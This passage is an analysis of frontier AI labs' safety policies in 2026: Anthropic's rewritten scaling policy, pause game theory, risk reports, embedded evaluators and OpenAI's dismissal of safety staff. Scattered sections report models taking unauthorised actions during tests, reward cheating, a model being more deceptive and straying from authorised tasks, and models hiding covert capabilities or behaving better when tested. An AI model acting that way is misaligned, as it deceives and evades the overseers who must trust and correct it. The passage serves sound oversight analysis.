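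By Karnofsky's blunter account, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last years or something equally drastic. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models had not reached those thresholds, because the opposite conclusion would have required the company to stop. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but it is a serious argument against firm promises to pause. The people who run the tests know the consequences of a bad result, and the more severe those consequences are for the company, the harder it is to trust a good result.

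The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create novel biological or chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards, applied to a wider range of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter, with security roughly at RAND's SL4, enough to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups. Anthropic believes safety requires these stricter measures but will not promise to take them alone. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors were lax. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

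Appendix A of the policy sets out those conditions. "Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
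| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying development and deployment as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

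These commitments leave out the most likely case. Suppose that Anthropic and two competitors are about to build highly capable models, and one of the competitors is careless. Anthropic has no commitment to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. It also has no commitment to delay if all three are careful but it can't obtain strong evidence of this. Under Appendix A, the commitment may therefore not apply when Anthropic is uncertain about its competitors, whereas the 2025 policy treated uncertainty about a model's capabilities as a reason to add safeguards.

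Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. Karnofsky described the commitments as mainly a signal of intentions and thought their benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this wording does not require it to pause.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for the rewrite rests on three premises:

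1. The risk to the world depends on what all frontier developers do, and no one company controls it.
2. If a careful developer pauses alone, less careful developers set the pace.
3. A careful developer at the frontier makes the world safer than it would be without one.

If all three are true, a careful developer should not promise that it will pause regardless of what others do. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

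Few people dispute the first premise, and GovAI's analysts agree that the collective action problem is real. The disagreement is over what a company may conclude from it, and centers on the difference between absolute and marginal risk.

Suppose that frontier AI has a 1.0% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and that the chance would be 0.9% if one firm stopped. The absolute risk is 1.0%, and the firm's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. If society will tolerate no more than 0.5%, the absolute risk is twice the limit, but the firm can correctly reply that stopping would remove only a tenth of that risk. If there are ten such firms, each adding 0.1 points, they can all give the same reply and all carry on, leaving the absolute risk at twice the limit.

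The figure of 0.9% also depends on a guess about how others would react. If the firm's customers and researchers moved to a less careful competitor, the risk without the firm might be 1.1%, and the firm would be making the world safer by continuing. If its competitors are racing mainly to keep up with it, they might slow down, and the risk might fall to 0.6%. The same models and safeguards could therefore give the firm a marginal risk of −0.1, 0.1 or 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can measure these figures, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to favor the first.

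Anthropic sets conditions on this kind of reasoning. If it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the assessment. These rules make the reasoning visible, which is valuable, but they don't provide the missing number.

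The example with ten firms suggests that a collective problem needs a rule for all ten. GovAI's analysis made this point and argued that Anthropic was lobbying for regulation less than its own reasoning required. Karnofsky considered sufficient regulation unlikely in the political climate of early 2026, but he thought the rewrite at least made clear to governments that they could not leave the matter to companies. In November, Amodei published an outline for legislation, which partly answers GovAI's criticism.

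### Whether a lone pause helps the least careful

Karnofsky supported the second premise by arguing that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. A company that paused alone would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He added that the leader in a race is usually the most credible person to propose a draw, so a company that fell behind by pausing would also lose influence over any later agreement.

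GovAI's analysts gave some weight to the argument for pausing. A pause would be a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and it might push governments to act. The company would not get the same effect by calling the risk unacceptable in a report and then justifying deployment. Karnofsky had considered this argument when explaining the rewrite. He thought a pause would work as a signal only if the company could show others the danger. In the grey zone, he thought, it can't, and people would assume it was raising a false alarm. He accepted that a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but did not trust himself to define them in advance.

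Commenters in a forum thread, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, reached a similar view. One doubted that anyone would feel safer if Anthropic had stopped six months earlier. Another thought it important that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos Preview for a specific, easily understood reason. A forum thread is weak evidence, but the Mythos case does suggest that outsiders find a pause more persuasive when they know the reason for it.

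How much a company loses by pausing alone depends heavily on how long it pauses. Suppose that the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months and that a paused company stands still. After six weeks, its competitors' horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(42/122), or about 1.27, and after a year it has grown eightfold. A company can recover quite easily from the first gap but would probably not return to the frontier after the second. The premise is therefore weak for pauses of a few weeks and strong for the pauses of several years that Karnofsky had in mind.

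Competitors could avoid the problem by pausing together. Under the scheme proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work, and other developers are notified and pause related work. They resume only after the capability has been analysed, precautions are in place and the work has been confirmed to meet agreed safety thresholds. In the mildest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

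A simple game shows when firms would keep such promises. Two firms, A and B, each decide whether to pause. The numbers are invented and rate how good each outcome is for each firm, counting both profit and danger.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both firms prefer a joint pause to a race. But if B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. The same is true of B, so they race and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the two firms promise each other to pause, each still gains by breaking the promise.

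A penalty can change this. If a firm that breaks its promise has a chance p of getting caught and then loses F, it will keep the promise when

3 > 4 − pF, or pF > 1.

With a penalty of 2, the chance of getting caught has to be above one half. If inspectors inside the company raise it to 80%, breaking the promise is worth 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 on average, and the pause holds. This is one reason Amodei wants outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and he calls them the key to verifying any agreement on pace.

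The pause can also hold without a penalty if the firms are frightened enough of the dangers of racing. Suppose both conclude that racing alone could easily cause a disaster, so the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2. Each firm then prefers to pause as long as the other does, and needs only good evidence that the other is pausing. The second scenario in Appendix A fits this situation.

Karnofsky did not think the AI industry in early 2026 resembled a prisoner's dilemma. A competitor that sees little danger and expects to win may prefer a race, which it values at 3.5, to a joint pause, which it values at 3. Such a firm has no reason to promise to pause, and only a government could make it pause.

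### Whether a careful firm at the frontier lowers the risk

Anthropic was founded on the third premise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the strategy a "race to the top". When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but the spread of safety frameworks gives it some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published one within about eight months of Anthropic's.

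Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still exert some of this influence from second place.

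Karnofsky's general view of risk can be used in reply, because he does not believe that the world must choose between dramatically better safety measures and near-certain disaster. If modest improvements each prevent some harm, a company that spreads them may do enough good to outweigh the harm from speeding up AI development, but if only very large improvements would help, the extra speed does only harm. Most of the disagreement about Anthropic is about whether modest improvements help, and evidence about any one company's conduct is unlikely to settle that.

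A company's influence can also make its competitors less careful. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and GovAI feared that some would treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything. Karnofsky thought there was little to lose, because he did not believe such a policy would make any frontier company pause for long on its own. He may be right, but even a promise that a company will probably break gives its staff and critics something to hold it to.

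On 18 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had called for a pause in 2023, condemned Anthropic for racing towards recursive self-improvement. Its statement came in the week the company began selling shares to the public. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, and the statement called for limits on Anthropic's political influence. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic the worst offender and alleged that its leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement is the company's competitive advantage.

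The claim about investors is Tegmark's own, but the rest of his complaint is hard to dismiss. In September Amodei had written that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors, and that developers should pursue this very carefully, "if at all". He and Tegmark agree that the process is dangerous but disagree about whether the world is safer with Anthropic taking part in it.

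### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Until 2026, most of this argument was hypothetical. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. Nolan reports that both companies traced the problem partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to cheat to get it.

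The incidents also prompted "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and their companies endorsed the letter within hours. In terms of the game, the signatories were saying that they preferred a joint pause to a race and did not trust promises alone to bring one about.

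In September, Amodei went further and called for the industry to slow down, citing the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits on pace, and that they try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

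Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no High or Critical level for such behaviour, so the company appears to have held the model back for a reason its published thresholds did not cover.

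This episode is the best evidence so far that a company can pause alone without being ruined. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, while OpenAI was not selling GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The decision seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks, and the company is still at the frontier.

But all these pauses were short, and the two leading companies made theirs within a few months of each other, so neither had to wait long while the other moved ahead. They provide little evidence about a pause of a year or more. Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would stop for long on its own has been correct so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

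### What Anthropic paused in November

Amodei announced several delays on 30 November 2026, and some reports confused them. One was a pause in a model's release, with no fixed length. A separate decision delayed the pre-training of a later model by six weeks, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

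| Activity | What Anthropic did | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it | When the filters against misuse are good enough for more capable models |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Delayed full deployment and limited its use | After further testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pre-training of the next frontier model | Moved it from November to January | In January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
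| Use of a new frontier model in research on capabilities | Introduced a trial waiting period | 14 days after training |
| Smaller-scale research and development | Continued it | No change |
| Models already on sale | Kept them available | No change |

Anthropic's pause covers only the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks old at the time, stayed on the market. The wording also seems to allow Anthropic to give a new model to vetted partners, as it did with Mythos Preview.

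The delay to pre-training slows capability growth more, but it is also partial. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that the smaller-scale research would let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants legislators to require. At the current pace of AI research, two weeks is enough time to test a new model but hardly enough to fix any problems found.

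Anthropic has at least assigned more people to the problems. Over the preceding months it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei said that no particular incident had led to the delay, which makes it different from the summer's pauses. The cost to the company is unclear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened that day, but one morning's trading is poor evidence that investors will reward a longer delay.

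Appendix A probably did not require any of this. By 10 November Anthropic had told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. That is also its test for a highly capable model, so it presumably had one or expected one soon. But OpenAI released a new frontier model a week later, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model too. There is also no sign that it had strong evidence of every competitor's safety. It paused because its leaders chose to, which is to their credit, but they can choose differently next time. If Anthropic starts training in January with the security work unfinished, it will not have broken any policy commitment to wait.

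## Accountability inside firms and checks from outside

Executives at every frontier developer rely on their own judgement when they decide whether a model is safe enough, as Anthropic's leaders did when they paused in November 2026. Whether anyone catches a bad judgement depends on who else sees the evidence and what they can do about it.

### Who decides and who can object at Anthropic

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions under Anthropic's policy. The officer approves decisions about developing and deploying models, proposes changes to the policy, interprets unclear passages and receives reports of breaches. Because the policy names one person, nobody can easily claim later that a skipped test was someone else's job. But an officer who helps write the rules, applies them and hears complaints about them is badly placed to notice flaws in their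 own reasoning.

Each of the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months goes through four steps:

1. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report with the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
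4. They send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the Trust therefore usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They must approve the report only when an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in the decision. Executives who wrongly conclude that a risk is low in absolute terms do not need that argument, so they do not need the board's approval.

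Employees can help check a company's risk reporting if they are allowed to read it. Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, all of those staff received the full version. Anthropic attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the evidence. That explanation is reasonable, but the change means fewer people can spot a misleading passage.

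Anthropic employees who suspect a breach of its policy can report it anonymously and can choose someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer to receive the report. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate, to update the board every quarter and to protect the person from retaliation. It also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. These channels are good at exposing known problems that others want to hide, such as a skipped test. However, they cover breaches of the policy, not dangerous decisions that comply with it.

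Staff also cannot report what they have not noticed. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with its contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These filters were the central part of the ASL-3 safeguards. Models also took unauthorised actions during tests in April 2026, and the company missed the first incident for about three months. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company did not begin reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

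### The August 2026 Risk Report

In its Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its filters. The 186-page report covers the company's models as of 15 July. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, Anthropic considers three kinds of catastrophe: models acting against their developers in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical or biological weapons.

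The ratings were reassuring, though less so than in February. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of Anthropic's report, the gap in the filters worsened the company's view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but it still rated this risk "low" or below.

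The argument about misalignment is the most formal part. Anthropic divides the danger into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind,

risk = P × H × U,

where P is the probability that the misalignment exists, H is the harm to expect if it does, and U is the share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. The total risk is the sum of the three. This is true by definition, so the conclusion depends entirely on the estimates.

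Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1%, H is 1,000 units of harm and the safeguards stop 90% of it. The risk is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1 unit. But if the models are better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believes, tests would miss more misalignment and safeguards would stop less of the harm. If P is really 10% and the safeguards stop only half the harm, the risk is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50 units. The first estimate was fifty times too low because one mistaken belief affected two of the three factors.

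Anthropic's argument depends on a belief of this kind. Its first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to work against their developers undetected. As Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Its claims together implied a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. That was prudent, but raising the rating by one grade is a small allowance for an error that could affect the whole calculation.

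The report was more impressive as a disclosure. In it, Anthropic revealed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. The company also admitted to training mistakes, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be useful, but he changed his mind because Anthropic had volunteered alarming information it could have withheld. He still thought it odd that cyberattacks were not among the report's main dangers, and he was not persuaded that blocking the eight listed routes to disaster would protect against an unlisted one.

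A published assessment lets outsiders test a company's reasoning and hold it to what it has said about its safeguards, but it cannot reveal problems the company doesn't know about. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the filters were still not running on contractors' conversations. Someone would have had to compare the documented safeguards with the software in use to find that gap.

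### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report on a "highly capable" model if the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review for any reason.

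The August report did not trigger the requirement, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model had crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust did not ask for a review either. Anthropic has nevertheless voluntarily worked with METR on several reviews of its reports. In one of them, in May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The reviews have been fairly thorough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR had received for an earlier review of a related report: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

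Under the formal procedure, the Trust approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. They may publish criticism of the report and the company's conduct if they leave out confidential details. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then the executives have already approved it. A reviewer can therefore expose a weak argument and influence the next decision, but will usually be too late to affect the current one.

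Anthropic also commissions an outside check, about once a year, of whether it followed the procedures it promised, such as publishing on time and briefing the Trust. The reviewers do not judge whether its conclusions were right, so a company could pass while badly misjudging the danger. The check is still worth having, because missed procedures are common and much easier to prove than bad judgement.

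GovAI's analysts thought in early 2026 that these arrangements left Anthropic "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic replied that few outside organisations could do this sort of review. GovAI answered that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

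OpenAI gives its board a more explicit power to intervene. Under its 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without waiting for the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. Directors of most companies can already overrule their executives, but putting that power in writing makes it harder for them to deny responsibility.

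Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigns approval to internal councils rather than one named officer. The company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk that the company has not reduced. Outsiders would have trouble finding out who at the company had approved a particular model, or on what evidence.

The staff who do the assessments matter as much as the committees that read them, and OpenAI has often reorganised its safety staff. The Next Web lists three teams that OpenAI closed or that broke up between May 2024 and February 2026. OpenAI had promised one of them 20% of its computing power. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that its research leaders on cybersecurity,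 biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). A reorganisation can improve safety work, but an outsider who has only the framework cannot tell whether it did.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's controls and habits, which nobody can test by questioning a model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Evaluators who work inside the company, with access like an employee's, can also look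 at training records and ordinary use.

Amodei promised such access in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. The companies have kept these promises to different degrees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members have company laptops and office space. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

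| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected materials, depending on the assessment |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Control over publication | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
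| Right to describe the limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction justified | Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |

The OpenAI assessments are narrower. Apollo has six people working for four months on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one very large training run, so it may find a serious problem there but will learn nothing about other runs.

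NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to let any in. By early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo could say so because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. If it hadn't had that right, the public might have mistaken an inconclusive report for a clean one.

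There are few evaluators. METR reviews Anthropic's reports, has staff inside Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI, but it can continue this work only while both companies agree. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic has published criteria for independence, including that an evaluator hold no shares in the company it assesses. Such criteria remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator may still soften a judgement to keep its access.

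### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

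OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company gave no details in public but said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

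The researchers gave their account in public posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that nobody put this in writing or said what he had done wrong, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to inspection. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

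OpenAI told Wang that the reason in her case was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

Nobody outside the company can establish which account is right. The researchers' version is more specific. OpenAI could rebut it with details of its own, if it has any, although an employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. OpenAI also has good reason to stop leaks of technical secrets. But the company investigated the alleged violations, judged them and chose what to disclose, so its statement is not independent evidence. A review by the board's safety committee or an outside lawyer, with a published conclusion,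 would be more credible.

The dismissals may have weakened oversight whichever account is true. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation. Employees who do not know what they may share tend to say less, and evaluators cannot ask about problems they have not heard of. The researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Later that month, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

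Anthropic's promise against retaliation might not have settled such a case either. It protects people who report breaches of the company's policy, so someone who lost their job for sharing too much with an evaluator would first have to show that this counted as reporting a breach.

### What the published grades measure

Several groups have graded companies using public information. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and one that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. The frameworks most often fell short on numerical limits on risk, thresholds for pausing development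 and a systematic search for unknown dangers.

The study comes from SaferAI, which Campos founded, and these gaps closely match the complaints he made in 2023. A company that doubts anyone can calculate the risk will score badly on such a test, however careful it is. The scores are most useful for measuring how far AI developers are from the practices of older industries, and even the highest-scoring developer is far from them.

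For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including present-day harms, safety frameworks, governance and plans for controlling far more capable AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies received a D or slightly worse. No company received higher than a D for its plans to control far more capable AI. The institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, but it leaves the grading to the panel.

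In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on their compliance with eight promises made in 2023, using what each had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. For the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero may reflect neglect, but a company with excellent security would also score zero if it disclosed nothing about it.

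All these studies rely on documents, and the strength of a company's framework doesn't show how well the company follows it. Graders in December 2025 could not have marked Anthropic down for the filters that were not running, because it had not yet disclosed the gap. The grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced the framework behind its score two months later.

### Whether a self-written policy constrains its author

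A company that writes, interprets and amends its own policy can always find a way to comply with it. Anthropic's changes to its policy give critics grounds for this concern. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the next safety level before building models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop, and eight days later it announced that it had activated ASL-3. It argued that the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of users with unfiltered access, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument may well be sound, but the timing of the change invites suspicion.

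Mowshowitz concludes that one should take these policies seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as though it had crossed a threshold even if it has not. He thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases on this basis. He would still prefer them to honour an inconvenient threshold, because people in a hurry to release a model are good at finding reasons a rule should not apply.

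Still, the policies have changed how firms behaved. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because its policy required them unless it could show that Opus 4 was far enough from the threshold. When it became hard to tell whether newer models had crossed a threshold for automating research, Anthropic promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It did so for Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic might have done some of this without a policy, but it did the work to a published standard and by a certain point. It describes this pressure on its own staff as one of the policy's past successes.

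Anthropic kept its commitments when they were expensive but feasible, such as building filters or writing reports, and amended them when they threatened to stop the company for a long time. A policy that a company writes for itself seems to be effective at getting work done on time but weak as an outside limit on the company. The main restraint on amendments is that Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes, which is how outsiders know about the 14 May amendment.

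Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 and could be the first to require an outside review. The company told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, but it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have crossed that threshold. The review requirement depends on which models a report covers, so Anthropic could argue that no review is due. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy's wording, but the Trust can ask for a review whatever the officer decides.

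## What governments require of firms and must do themselves

A company that writes its own safety policy can rewrite it when a promise becomes too expensive. Legislators can make that harder by requiring the company to publish its promises, fining it for breaking them or giving an official the power to stop a model. Governments must also do some work themselves, because no company can set limits for its competitors or negotiate with China.

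### California, New York and the European Union

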